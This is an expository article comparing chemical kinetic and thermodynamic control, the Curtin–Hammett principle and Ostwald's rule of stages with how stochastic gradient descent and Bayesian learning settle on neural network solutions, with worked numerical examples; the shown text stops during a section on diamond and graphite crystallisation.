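# Kinetic versus thermodynamic control and Ostwald's rule of stages as models for neural network learning

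## Free energy, barriers and gradient training

Chemists use kinetic and thermodynamic control to explain why a reaction that could yield several products yields mostly one. Under thermodynamic control, the main product is the most stable one, because the products have time to turn into one another. Under kinetic control, the main product is the one that forms fastest, and a more stable one may hardly appear. Ostwald's rule of stages is the related tendency of less stable forms of a substance to appear first and later give way to more stable ones.

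Neural networks can behave similarly. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples. Some networks improve in stages, staying at one level of performance for a long time before moving to a better one. Others never reach a solution that would be better according to statistical theory. As in a chemical reaction, the final state may be the best one available or only the easiest to reach.

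The comparison draws on physical chemistry, Bayesian statistics and the study of network training, which developed separately. In *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Truong (2026) proposed a common framework for abrupt changes in deep learning and in chemical reactions held away from equilibrium, and knew of no earlier synthesis. Nobody appears to have applied Ostwald's rule by name to network training, so any parallel between the rule and a result about networks is an inference unless it is attributed to a named work.

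### Two valleys and a ridge

Diamond is an example of a state that lasts without being the most stable one. At 25 °C, graphite's free energy is 2.9 kilojoules per mole lower than diamond's (a mole of carbon weighs 12 grams), so diamond should turn into graphite. Zhou, Moore and Garand (2024) explain in *Kinetic Metastability* that this change would break a great many carbon–carbon bonds, each of which takes 346 kilojoules per mole to break, and that at body temperature it is too slow to detect in a human lifetime.

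A cross-section through a landscape with two valleys can represent a system with two phases. Each point along the ground is one configuration, or arrangement of the atoms, and the height there is its energy. Each valley is a phase, a region of configurations that behaves as one kind of state. The ridge between the valleys is the barrier. Heat constantly kicks the system at random, which moves it around its valley floor and very occasionally pushes it over the ridge.

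A valley's stability depends on its width as well as its depth. A wide valley contains more configurations than a narrow one. The entropy S = k ln Ω measures this, where Ω is the number of configurations and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The free energy F = E − TS combines depth and width, where E is the energy and T is the temperature. At a fixed temperature, the most stable phase has the lowest free energy, so a shallow, wide valley can be more stable than a deep, narrow one.

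This follows from the Boltzmann weight. In equilibrium, a configuration with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/kT). When the system takes energy E from its surroundings, the surroundings lose entropy E/T, which reduces the number of configurations available to them by the factor exp(−E/kT). Because all joint configurations of system and surroundings are equally likely, the probability of the system's configuration falls by the same factor. A valley's probability is the sum over its configurations, which is proportional to exp(−F/kT), where F is the valley's free energy.

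An invented example shows how the trade-off between a valley's width and depth depends on temperature. Suppose valley B lies 2kT below valley A. If they are equally wide, B holds e², or about 7.4, times as much probability as A. If A is twenty times wider, it holds 20/7.4, or about 2.7, times as much as B, although its floor is higher. If the temperature is then halved and the landscape stays the same, the energy difference equals 4kT in the new units. B's advantage from depth grows to a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so B now holds about 2.7 times as much probability as A.

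That calculation does not include the height of the ridge. Steane (2026), in *The main formulae in statistical thermal physics*, accordingly restricts the Boltzmann formula to thermal equilibrium. The lecture notes *The Fundamentals of Statistical Mechanics* define equilibrium as the state of a system that has been left alone long enough for its probabilities to stop changing and for every trace of its starting conditions to vanish. The time this takes depends on the ridge.

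For that, chemists use the Arrhenius equation, which gives a reaction's rate as A·exp(−barrier/kT). The textbook chapter *Kinetics* has the same formula per mole, with the gas constant R in place of k. A reflects how often molecules collide and in what orientation, and the exponential reflects the fraction of collisions with enough energy to cross the barrier. In the valley picture, A is the number of attempts per second. At a trillion attempts per second, a barrier of 10kT takes about 20 nanoseconds to cross on average, one of 30kT takes about ten seconds, and one of 60kT takes more than three million years.

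The Boltzmann weight gives the proportions that the phases would reach with unlimited time, and the Arrhenius rate determines how long they take to reach them. Lowering the temperature can favor a phase while making it slower to reach. In the example, suppose the ridge stands 10kT above the floor of A. Halving the temperature makes B the more stable phase, but it also doubles the ridge's height relative to kT, which raises the average number of attempts needed to leave A from about 22,000 to nearly 500 million.

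A phase in this position is metastable, meaning it is stable against small disturbances although another phase has lower free energy. IUPAC, the international body that standardises chemical terms, requires the barrier to be considerably higher than kT. Zhou, Moore and Garand give an example where both formulas are easy to apply. 1,2-difluoroethene has cis and trans forms, and the trans form has a free energy 5 kilojoules per mole higher. At 25 °C, where thermal energy is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole, the equilibrium mixture would contain one trans molecule for every seven or eight cis ones. But the barrier to rotation about the double bond is so high that pure trans stays trans at room temperature. The two forms interconvert and reach their equilibrium proportions only when heated.

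### How gradient training moves a network

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that squeezes six inputs through two internal units and is trained to reconstruct them. The network has 18 parameters, or adjustable numbers, where large language models have billions. Its loss, the number that measures how badly it does on the examples, is the squared difference between input and reconstruction, averaged over examples.

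Every setting of the parameters has a loss, so the losses form a landscape over the space of all settings. The two-valley picture also applies here, with parameter settings in place of arrangements of atoms and loss in place of energy. But the picture is a cross-section of a space that may have 18 dimensions or billions, so a ridge that looks impassable may have a low pass in a direction the drawing leaves out.

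Training usually starts from random parameters and goes downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats one small step many times:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(t)

Here w(t) is all the parameters after t steps, and g(t) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises most steeply. The learning rate η scales each step. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be slow, so SGD estimates it from a small random batch of B examples, where B is called the batch size.

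The gradient of a random batch differs from the gradient over the full dataset. The difference averages to zero, and its covariance, in the notation of *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, is C(w)/B, where B is the batch size and C(w) describes how much the gradients of single examples vary at w. Halving the batch size therefore doubles the variance. Each step with learning rate η adds random movement with variance proportional to η²/B, and a run needs about 1/η steps to travel a given distance downhill. Over that distance, the variance of the random movement adds up to an amount proportional to η/B. This is why researchers often treat the learning rate divided by the batch size as an effective temperature for SGD.

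In the textbook picture, thermal noise is equally strong in every direction and in every valley. Minibatch noise has a covariance C(w) that depends on the parameters w, so it can be strong along some directions and weak along others, and it changes as the parameters move. If every example has zero gradient at some setting of the parameters, the noise there disappears and SGD stops. These differences affect whether SGD satisfies detailed balance, the condition that in the steady state every transition is as frequent as its reverse.

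Much of SGD training is plain descent along the gradient, with no barrier that noise must help the network cross. A long plateau in the loss curve may mean that noise has not yet carried the network over a barrier, or only that the gradient is small. The Arrhenius equation applies only to the first case.

### The Bayesian posterior as a Boltzmann weight

A Bayesian learner does not move through the landscape at all. It starts with a prior, a probability for each parameter setting before any data arrive, and uses the data to revise those probabilities into a posterior. By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability that the setting gives to the data. For n independent data points, that second factor is a product of n probabilities. Take the loss L to be the average, over the data points, of minus the logarithm of each probability (squared error is a version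 of this, up to constants, when errors follow a bell curve). The product then becomes exp(−nL), and

posterior(w) ∝ exp(−n·L(w)) × prior(w)

This has the form of a Boltzmann weight, with loss in place of energy and the number of data points, n, in place of 1/kT, so n acts as an inverse temperature. When n is small, the posterior spreads over many settings, as a hot system spreads over many configurations, and as n grows it concentrates around the settings of lowest loss. The parallel is an old one, which Balasubramanian drew in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, with a temperature of 1/N for N data points.

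The arithmetic of the two-valley example also applies here, and doubling the data has the same effect as halving the temperature. Suppose that region A of parameter space has a loss 0.02 higher than region B and twenty times the prior volume. At n = 100, the difference in loss favors B by a factor of e², so A still has about 2.7 times as much posterior probability as B. At n = 200, the factor is e⁴, and B has about 2.7 times as much as A. The two regions are equally probable at about n = 150. This example holds the volumes fixed, whereas in a real model the relevant volume around each solution shrinks as n grows, at a rate that depends on the solution's local learning coefficient.

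LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, match the physical and Bayesian quantities term by term. Some of these quantities also have looser counterparts in SGD.

| | Physical system | Bayesian learner | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Arrangement of atoms | Parameter setting | Parameter setting |
| Height | Energy | Average loss on n data points | The same loss, estimated from batches |
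| Width | Number of configurations | Prior volume | Volume of nearby low-loss settings |
| Spread | Temperature | 1/n | Learning rate and batch size |
| Clock | Time | None | Number of steps |

LaMont and Wiggins add that theirs is one of at least two proposals for identifying the temperature. One can equally well fix the temperature at 1 and call n·L the energy, in which case more data increases energy differences instead of lowering the temperature. Definitions of free energy also vary. Chen and colleagues use minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight before normalisation, and LaMont and Wiggins divide that quantity by the sample size. Neither choice changes which region has the larger share of the posterior at a given n.

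### Sample size and training time

The last row of the table matters most for any comparison with chemistry. A posterior is defined for each n and does not take time to form, so barriers cannot delay it. If region B has the lower free energy at n = 200, most of the posterior weight lies there, however high the loss between A and B. An ideal Bayesian learner is therefore at equilibrium by definition, and kinetic control cannot occur. A program that samples from the posterior does take time to run, and if it starts in A, it may take very long to find B. Until it does, its samples do not represent the posterior.

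With SGD, by contrast, training time can increase while n stays fixed. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained their small network on 1,000 data points for 4,500 passes through the data, or 225,000 steps, with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. Because n stayed at 1,000, a Bayesian learner would have had the same posterior at the first step as at the last. Any change in the network during training therefore happened at constant "temperature" in the Bayesian sense.

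The mathematician Daniel Murfet, a co-author of that study, distinguished two meanings of "learning" in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. In Bayesian statistics, learning is the change in probabilities as more data come in, while people in deep learning usually mean training by SGD. Murfet expected some resemblance between the two but said that the step from one to the other had no rigorous justification. Chen and colleagues likewise write that a jump of the posterior at some sample size need not be related to a jump of an SGD run at some step, although they conjecture that many SGD jumps have a counterpart in the posterior.

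*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its relation to stages in SGD training as still a conjecture. Research on solvable models makes a similar separation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes one body of work that computes test error as a function of the number of examples relative to the size of the problem, and another that follows SGD itself, with learning rate, batch size and training time among the variables. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally infeasible for real networks, according to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), so practitioners search for low loss on a fixed dataset with methods such as SGD.

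Large language models are often trained on each example only once. In that case, t steps with batch size B use t·B examples, so the step count and the sample size grow together. This makes SGD training more like Bayesian updating, but the two still differ. The parameters that SGD reaches depend on the order of the examples, the initial parameters and the learning rate, none of which affects the posterior after t·B independent examples.

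## Products chosen by speed and products chosen by stability

When one starting material can turn into two products, their proportions may vary with the temperature and the time allowed. Under kinetic control the proportions depend on how fast each product forms, and under thermodynamic control they depend on how stable each product is. IUPAC's *kinetic control of product composition* (1997) and *thermodynamic control of product composition* apply these terms to conditions rather than substances, and the first entry counts reaction time among the conditions. The same mixture can therefore be under kinetic control after ten minutes and under thermodynamic control after a month.

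### Hydrogen bromide and butadiene

The standard example is the addition of hydrogen bromide to butadiene, a chain of four carbon atoms with a double bond at each end. The hydrogen attaches to the first carbon, and the bromine then attaches either to the second, giving the 1,2 product, or to the fourth, giving the 1,4 product.

According to OpenStax's *Kinetic versus Thermodynamic Control of Reactions*, the reaction yields the 1,2 and 1,4 products in a ratio of 71 to 29 at 0 °C and 15 to 85 at 40 °C. If a chemist makes the mixture at 0 °C and then warms it to 40 °C with hydrogen bromide present, the ratio slowly changes to 15 to 85. The 1,2 product therefore forms faster, but the 1,4 product is more stable.

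Both products come from the same intermediate. The hydrogen attaches first, without its electron, leaving a positively charged molecule whose charge is spread over the second and fourth carbons. The negatively charged bromide ion can then attach to either carbon. The educational publisher JoVE attributes the speed of the 1,2 route to its transition state, the highest-energy point on the path, where the positive charge sits on a carbon that stabilises it better. Lumen Learning's *1,3- or Conjugated Dienes. Electrophilic and Radical Addition* (1977), a textbook chapter by Roberts and Caserio, describes the same competition with hydrogen chloride. Either product can turn back into the charged intermediate, but this happens slowly at low temperature.

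### The two ratios

Call the faster-forming product P and the more stable product Q. Let b be the height of each product's barrier above the reactant, and s the depth of each product below the reactant, both measured as free energies per mole. Early on, when almost no product has returned to the reactant,

P : Q = exp[(b_Q − b_P)/RT]

At equilibrium,

Q : P = exp[(s_Q − s_P)/RT]

RT is the per-mole version of kT and equals about 0.59 kilocalories per mole at 298 K, or 25 °C. (One kilocalorie is 4.184 kilojoules.)

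The formula for the early product ratio comes from the Arrhenius equation, in which each product forms at a rate proportional to exp(−b/RT), where b is its barrier. Both products form from the same reactant, so the reactant's concentration cancels in the ratio of their rates, leaving only the difference in barriers. These barriers are free energies, so they depend on the width of the pass between reactant and product as well as its height. At the same energy, a wide pass has a lower free-energy barrier than a narrow one.

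The final formula follows from the forward and reverse reactions between the reactant and each product. For Q, the forward barrier is b_Q and the reverse barrier is b_Q + s_Q. At equilibrium the forward and reverse rates are equal, so b_Q cancels and the amount of Q relative to the reactant is exp(s_Q/RT). The same holds for P, and dividing the two amounts gives the formula. Roberts and Caserio reach the same result by multiplying and dividing the four rate constants, two forward and two reverse.

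The formulas give small energy differences for the hydrogen bromide figures. If the 71:29 mixture is purely kinetic, the two barriers differ by about 0.5 kilocalories per mole. If the 15:85 mixture is at equilibrium, the 1,4 product is more stable by about 1.1 kilocalories per mole. A difference of less than twice RT is enough to determine which product dominates.

### A worked example

Suppose that P has a barrier of 20.0 kilocalories per mole and Q has one of 21.5, and that P lies 3 kilocalories per mole below the reactant and Q lies 5 below it. The barriers differ by 1.5, so at 298 K the ratio of P to Q is initially exp(1.5/0.592), or about 13 to 1. The stabilities differ by 2, so at equilibrium the ratio of Q to P is exp(2/0.592), or about 29 to 1.

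To find how long each stage takes, chemists use the Eyring equation, a version of the Arrhenius equation that sets the number of attempts per second to kT/h, where h is Planck's constant. At 298 K this is about 6.2 trillion. A barrier of 20.0 gives a rate of 0.013 per second, and one of 21.5 gives 0.0011 per second. Together the two paths use up half of the reactant in 48 seconds and 99 percent of it in a little over five minutes.

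The return to reactant is much slower. A molecule of P must cross a barrier of 23.0 kilocalories per mole to become reactant again, which takes 3.3 hours on average. It then usually falls back into P, because the barrier to P is lower than the barrier to Q, and only about one return in fourteen leads to Q. The change from P to Q therefore takes about 3.3 × 13.6 hours, or 45 hours. The Eyring equation gives a similar time, 42 hours, for a single barrier of 24.5 kilocalories per mole, which is the height of the barrier to Q measured from P. A molecule of Q must cross a barrier of 26.5 kilocalories per mole to become reactant again, which takes about 51 days.

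Solving the rate equations for all three states gives the mixture at any time:

| Time | Reactant | P | Q | P : Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 42% | 54% | 4% | 13 : 1 |
| 10 minutes | under 1% | 92% | 8% | 12 : 1 |
| 1 hour | under 1% | 90% | 9% | 10 : 1 |
| 1 day | under 1% | 55% | 45% | 1.2 : 1 |
| 2 days | under 1% | 33% | 67% | 1 : 2 |
| 1 week | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% | 1 : 18 |
| 1 month | under 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 1 : 29 |

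The products are present in equal amounts after about 28 hours. The change has a timescale of two days, but it is still incomplete at that point, with only twice as much Q as the other product.

If the barriers and depths stay the same, heating the flask to 350 K (77 °C) shortens the slow stage from 44 hours to about five minutes but shrinks Q's final lead to 18 to 1. Both P's early lead and Q's final lead are larger at lower temperatures. A chemist who wants Q therefore chooses the lowest temperature at which the mixture can reach equilibrium in the time available. A chemist who wants P can stop the reaction after ten minutes and cool the flask to −78 °C, the temperature of dry ice. At that temperature, a molecule of P would take more than 400,000 years on average to climb out of its valley.

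### What the formulas assume

Both formulas require competing paths from a common starting point, but the product that forms faster can also be the more stable one. If Q had both the lower barrier and the lower free energy, it would be the main product at every stage, and an observer could not tell from its dominance which kind of control was operating.

The final formula also requires that the products can change into one another, either directly or, as in both examples, through an earlier state. If a chemist removes a product as soon as it forms, it cannot change back, and the products keep their early proportions however long the reaction runs.

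OpenStax describes the cold reaction of butadiene as irreversible, which is true in practice only over a limited time. In the worked example, P forms almost irreversibly over ten minutes but quite reversibly over a month, although the molecules are the same. Kinetic control requires only that the reverse reaction be slow compared with the time allowed, though some textbooks equate it with irreversibility.

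Conditions must also stay fixed. Changing the temperature or solvent alters the rates and usually the final ratio, so a mixture that was warm and then cold may match neither formula at its present temperature.

A claim of kinetic or thermodynamic control needs to state a time and temperature. Purely kinetic control would require that no product convert back, and exact equilibrium would take forever, so real mixtures lie between the two. Chemists often treat a mixture of two interconverting products as settled after about 3.5 times the reciprocal of their summed conversion rates. In the worked example that is a little over six days, when the ratio of Q to the other product is about 16 to 1, still noticeably below its equilibrium value.

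### How chemists discovered and test the difference

Chemists noticed early that speed and stability are separate. In a textbook of 1782, Antoine-François de Fourcroy warned beginners not to judge the strength of the attraction between two substances by how fast they combine. In 1944 the organic chemists Robert Burns Woodward and Harold Baer studied the reaction of a ring-shaped compound, pentamethylenefulvene, with maleic anhydride. At room temperature one form of the product crystallised first. When they left the remaining liquid for several weeks, large crystals of a second form appeared, and at higher temperatures the second form appeared sooner. They explained this with two energy curves that cross, so that the path with the lower barrier leads to the less stable product.

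Four years later, Catchpole, Hughes and Ingold (1948), in *Rearrangement and substitution in anionotropic systems*, independently reached a similar account while re-examining an older reaction that produced two acetates, one of which then turned into the other. The names "kinetic control" and "thermodynamic control" seem to have first appeared in Jack Hine's 1956 textbook. Berson (2006), in *Kinetics, Thermodynamics, and the Problem of Selectivity*, asks why the idea took decades to become fundamental to organic chemistry.

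Woodward and Baer's observations correspond to tests that chemists still use. The simplest is to watch the mixture over time. If the proportions drift after the reactant has gone, the products are interconverting and the early mixture was not at equilibrium. Warming the 71:29 mixture of bromides is a test of this kind. Steady proportions are weaker evidence of equilibrium, because the drift may be too slow to notice. In the worked example, the ratio of P to Q falls only from 12:1 to 10:1 between ten minutes and an hour, and a chemist with imprecise measurements could easily mistake that for equilibrium. A stronger test starts one flask from pure P and another from pure Q. The final mixture is independent of the starting material only if both flasks reach the same proportions.

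Another test is to change the temperature and see whether the main product switches. With hydrogen bromide it does, and the measured ratio changes from 71:29 at 0 °C to 15:85 at 40 °C. If the reaction were under kinetic control at both temperatures, a barrier difference of 0.5 kilocalories per mole would give about 69:31 at 40 °C. If it were at equilibrium at both, the ratio at 0 °C would be about 12:88. Neither prediction matches the measurements, so the kind of control must have changed between the two temperatures. This reasoning assumes that the energy differences barely change over 40 degrees.

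### When the starting forms reach equilibrium and the products do not

Equilibrium in one part of a system does not put the products under thermodynamic control. The Curtin–Hammett principle, named after the chemists David Curtin and Louis Hammett, covers the case in which two starting forms, A and B, turn into each other quickly. A also turns irreversibly into product C, and B into product D. Since A and B are in equilibrium, it is tempting to expect C and D in the same ratio as A and B. The principle gives a different answer:

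D : C = exp[(height of A's pass − height of B's pass)/RT]

Here both heights are measured from the same level. The formula combines the share of molecules in each form with the speed at which each form reacts, and these can favor different products.

Suppose that B lies 1 kilocalorie per mole above A, so that at 298 K only about 16 percent of the molecules are in form B. Suppose also that the barrier from A to product C is 20.5 kilocalories per mole and the barrier from B to product D is 18.0. Measured from A, the two transition states lie at 20.5 and 19.0, and this difference of 1.5 makes D form about 13 times as fast as C. More than nine tenths of the product comes from B, the rarer form, because A replaces B as fast as B reacts. The ratio of D to C does not change with time, since neither product can turn back into A or B.

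In real reactions, the ratio of products can differ from the ratio of the forms that produce them. N-methylpiperidine, a ring-shaped molecule, flips quickly between a form in which its methyl group points outward and one in which it points up or down. The outward form is more stable by 3.16 kilocalories per mole, so at room temperature it outnumbers the other by about 200 to 1. When chemists oxidise the compound, the ratio of products is only 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, so the rare form must react about eleven times as fast as the common one. In the methylation of tropanes, another family of ring compounds, the less stable form can yield the main product.

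The Curtin–Hammett principle holds only if the starting forms, A and B, interconvert much faster than they react, by a factor of at least ten in a common rule of thumb. If A and B never interconvert and both react completely, the product ratio equals the ratio in which the chemist supplied them. When the principle holds, the product ratio does not depend on the starting mixture, but the reaction still need not favor the most stable products.

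IUPAC's definition of thermodynamic control also covers equilibrium among intermediates that form in or after the slowest step. Products that cannot interconvert may therefore count as thermodynamically controlled if such an equilibrium sets their proportions. Anyone who calls an outcome thermodynamic should specify which states had time to interconvert.

### From molecules to training runs

In a set of lecture slides, Carrera (2007) separates dynamics, which follows reactions at the scale of molecules, from kinetics, which measures how the makeup of a whole mixture changes with time. A product ratio describes the mixture, since any single molecule is one product or the other at a given moment. Even a milligram of the butadiene bromides contains more than a billion billion molecules, and 71:29 is the ratio between the numbers of molecules of the two products.

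A neural network in training resembles a single molecule more than a flask of molecules, because each run follows one path and ends at one setting of the parameters. The counterpart of a product ratio is therefore the share of independent runs that end in each solution, where the runs have the same network design, data and training settings but different random starting parameters and batches. This correspondence is an inference from the chemistry, but researchers already measure closely related quantities.

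*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) estimated the probability that SGD ends at a given function when it trains a network on a given dataset. Different parameter settings can compute the same function, so this groups runs by what the network does rather than by its exact parameters. Mingard compared these probabilities with estimates of the Bayesian posterior probability of the same functions, across a range of network designs and datasets. The posterior was the main determinant of where SGD ended, and settings such as batch size and learning rate had smaller effects.

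In chemical terms, the SGD probabilities are a measured product ratio and the posterior probabilities are the equilibrium ratio. The two roughly agree, but they could do so even if SGD had not reached equilibrium. A function that many parameter settings compute has a large share of the posterior, and SGD may also find it easily. Speed and stability would then favor the same function, and the final shares alone would not show which one determined the outcome. Mingard attributes the agreement to the network's mapping from parameters to functions, which would favor the same functions under either kind of control.

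The Bayesian counterpart of the final formula has a mathematical basis. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considers Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise. With the right amount of noise, small enough steps and enough of them, it produces samples from the posterior. The chance that a sample falls in a particular valley is then proportional to the posterior weight summed over that whole valley, which the paper identifies with the evidence for that solution. If F is minus the logarithm of this weight, then the shares of two valleys at equilibrium stand in the ratio

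A : B = exp(F_B − F_A)

This is the chemist's final formula with RT equal to 1, and it carries the same premise about time.

The formula for the early product ratio is harder to apply to neural networks, because much of SGD training is descent with no barrier to cross. Kinetic control can still describe such training in the broad sense that the ease of reaching a solution decides the outcome, but the share of runs that reach each solution then has to be found by counting them.

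Measuring how often SGD reaches each solution takes many runs. Suppose that SGD favors one solution over another by 13 to 1, the early ratio in the worked example. Three independent runs would all end in the favored solution about 80 percent of the time. An experimenter would need about 40 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the rarer solution even once, and more to estimate the ratio. The experimenter could estimate the ratio from a single run only if that run moved back and forth between the solutions many times, so that the time spent in each could replace the count, and this does not happen under kinetic control.

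*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) measured how many steps networks took to escape a saddle, a flat place in the loss landscape from which some direction leads down. The experiments used three random seeds, numbers that fix a run's random choices, for each combination of settings. The waiting times differed substantially between seeds, as one would expect when chance determines how soon a run finds a shallow way down. Even so, at every learning rate the wait grew with the size of the dataset. The comparison covers only settings in which all three runs converged within 50,000 steps, so it depends on that time limit, much as a chemist's yield depends on when the reaction stopped.

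In training, fixed conditions mean a constant dataset, batch size and learning rate. Many schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, which resembles cooling the flask and may freeze the share of runs in each solution. To test whether runs can move back from one solution to the other, one could start some runs in each, train them all under identical conditions, and see whether both groups end up with the same shares. If they do not, the return is either too slow for the time allowed or impossible. It may be impossible under SGD because its noise can vanish at some solutions.

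As in the Curtin–Hammett case, a network might wander widely through one region of parameter space until its position no longer depends on where it started, then leave permanently through one of two exits. The share of runs taking each exit would not depend on the starting parameters, and an experimenter might mistake this for a sign of equilibrium. But the shares would depend only on the exits, and more training would not move any run to the better solution.

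## Ostwald's rule: why a less stable form often appears first

Many substances can crystallise in two or more arrangements, called polymorphs, which differ in stability. Calcium carbonate, the main constituent of chalk, has three common polymorphs. Hadjittofis, Vargas and Litster (2022), in *Exploring the role of crystal habit in the Ostwald rule of stages*, crystallised it from strongly oversaturated water. Vaterite appeared first, then aragonite, and finally calcite, the most stable of the three, while the earlier crystals dissolved. Kinetic control explains why the polymorph that forms fastest appears first, but not why that polymorph is so often a less stable one.

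### What Ostwald wrote in 1897

The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald described this pattern in an 1897 article. One of his examples was sodium chlorate, which crystallized from an oversaturated solution in a water-containing form, although that form dissolves much more easily than the dry salt. He wrote that a system leaving one state for a more stable one goes to "the nearest one" rather than the most stable state available (translated by Meister, 2021, in *Ostwald's step rule*).

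"Nearest" is ambiguous in Ostwald's rule. Hedges and Whitelam (2011), in *Limit of validity of Ostwald's rule of stages*, take it to mean nearest in free energy to the starting phase. Threlfall (2003), in *Structural and Thermodynamic Explanations of Ostwald's Rule*, attributes to Ostwald the claim that the least stable polymorph forms first. The two versions are equivalent, because among the forms more stable than the solution, the least stable is the closest to it in free energy. In 1933 Stranski and Totomanow proposed instead that the form with the lowest free-energy barrier appears first. Suppose that three crystal forms lie 1, 3 and 5 units below the solution in free energy, with barriers of 20, 12 and 25 units respectively. The form at depth 1 should appear first if nearness in free energy decides the order, but the form at depth 3 should appear first if barrier height does.

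According to Wolf and Vekilov (2026), in *Navigating Classical and Nonclassical Realms of Nucleation and Crystallization*, Ostwald said clearly that his rule could be violated, for example when foreign ions were present, so he did not claim it as a law. The rule also doesn't specify how long each stage lasts. An intermediate form may last for seconds or for geological ages, and the most stable form may never appear during the period of observation.

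The physicist Daan Frenkel (2008) called it counter-intuitive that a less stable form often appears first, because the thermodynamic driving force is largest for the most stable form. The classical explanation is that a new crystal starts very small, and at that size its surface matters more than its interior.

### The cost of a surface

A solution is supersaturated when it holds more dissolved material than it would at equilibrium with the crystal. Crystallising then lowers the free energy. Let Δg be the amount released per unit volume of crystal, which is the driving force, and let γ be the surface energy, the cost of each unit area of boundary between crystal and solution. A spherical crystal of radius r changes the free energy by

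ΔG(r) = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³Δg

The surface term grows with the square of the radius and the volume term with its cube. For a tiny crystal the surface term is larger, so growth raises the free energy and the crystal tends to dissolve again. For a large one the volume term wins. The turning point is where the slope, 8πrγ − 4πr²Δg, equals zero, which gives the critical radius r* = 2γ/Δg. Putting this radius back into the first formula gives the height of the barrier:

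ΔG* = 16πγ³/(3Δg²)

A crystal of exactly this size, the critical nucleus, is equally likely to grow or dissolve. Wolf and Vekilov put typical critical nuclei at between four and a thousand molecules. The number of nuclei that form per second in a given volume follows the same exponential law as the rate of a chemical reaction, J = J₀ exp(−ΔG*/kT), where J₀ depends on how often molecules attach. Josiah Willard Gibbs attributed the barrier to the crystal's surface in 1876, and Max Volmer and others developed the full classical nucleation theory in the 1920s and 1930s.

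The formula resolves Frenkel's puzzle because the barrier scales with the cube of the surface energy but only the inverse square of the driving force. If the stable form has 1.5 times the driving force and 1.5 times the surface energy of the metastable form, its barrier is 1.5³/1.5² = 1.5 times as high. When the metastable form faces a barrier of 20kT, the stable form then faces one of 30kT, and with equal J₀ the metastable form nucleates e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as fast. To nucleate at the same rate, the stable form would need 1.84 times the driving force of the metastable form.

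### How concentration changes the order

The driving force per molecule is kT ln(c/c_e), where c is the concentration and c_e is the solubility, the concentration at which a crystal neither grows nor dissolves. A more stable form has a lower solubility, so its driving force is always larger, but the ratio between the two driving forces shrinks as the concentration rises. In an invented example, the metastable form has a solubility of 2 and the stable form 1, the stable form's surface energy is 1.5 times the metastable form's, and a molecule takes up the same volume in both. The table gives the stable form's driving force and barrier as multiples of the metastable form's.

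| Concentration | Driving force of stable form | Barrier of stable form | Form with the lower barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Metastable form has none | Metastable form cannot nucleate | Stable |
| 4 | 2.0 times | 0.84 times | Stable |
| 4.6 | 1.84 times | Equal | Neither |
| 8 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | Metastable |
| 64 | 1.2 times | 2.3 times | Metastable |

Ostwald's pattern therefore appears only above a certain concentration. *Casting a bright light on Ostwald's rule of stages* (De Yoreo, 2022) divides concentrations into four ranges. No crystal can form in the lowest range, and only the stable form can in the next. In the third range both can form, but the stable one still has the lower barrier. Classical theory predicts the rule only in the highest range, where the less stable form has the lower barrier. The calcium carbonate experiments are consistent with this, since the sequence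 from vaterite to calcite appeared at supersaturations above 2,500. The twofold difference in solubility in the example is large, because few pairs of polymorphs differ by more than that, according to *Thermodynamic vs. Kinetic Basis for Polymorph Selection* (2019).

All of this depends on the less stable form having the lower surface energy. Ostwald argued that less stable forms resemble the solution more closely and are therefore easier to make. Some evidence supports the assumption about surface energy. Söhnel (1982) found that more soluble salts generally have lower surface energies in water, although Meister notes exceptions. De Yoreo compares potassium dihydrogen phosphate, which is very soluble and has a surface energy of about 20 millijoules per square metre, with barium sulfate, which hardly dissolves and has a surface energy of about 150. At a supersaturation where the phosphate's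 barrier is only 2kT, barium sulfate's would be more than 800kT. These are different substances in separate solutions, and polymorphs of one substance differ far less.

Surface energy can also reverse the order of stability. In the example at concentration 8, the "metastable" form has a lower free energy than an equally large crystal of the stable form until the radius reaches 1.5 times the critical radius. De Yoreo, following the geochemist Alexandra Navrotsky, argues that such a reversal makes Ostwald's rule nearly certain to hold. He applies similar reasoning to an experiment in which Niozu and colleagues took X-ray images of more than a million xenon nanoparticles. The particles first had randomly stacked layers of atoms, which are favoured at small sizes because random stacking has more possible arrangements, and later changed to the regular stacking of bulk xenon. The first form to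 appear may thus be the equilibrium form for its size, which would make it hard to call the outcome purely kinetic.

### Graphite from molten carbon

In carbon, a difference in surface energy can lead the less stable form to crystallise. Diamond is more stable than graphite at high pressure. Donadio, Berrens and colleagues (2025), in *Metastability and Ostwald Step Rule in the Crystallisation of Diamond and Graphite*, simulated liquid carbon with a machine-learning model of the forces between atoms, trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. They cooled 4,096 atoms from 5,000 to 3,500 kelvin in 25 nanoseconds at constant pressure. Graphite crystallised at pressures up to 15 gigapascals (about 150,000 atmospheres), roughly 7 gigapascals above the pressure at which diamond becomes more stable.

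Donadio and colleagues then calculated nucleation rates separately, with a method that follows rare events in steps. Graphite nucleated faster at 13 gigapascals, the two rates were about equal at 15, and diamond nucleated faster at 17. Fitting the classical formula to these rates gave surface energies of 1.15 joules per square metre for graphite and about 2.0 for diamond, a ratio of 1.74. In that formula, the barrier to nucleation is proportional to the cube of the surface energy divided by the square of the driving force per unit volume, so diamond needs about 2.3 times graphite's driving force to nucleate equally fast.

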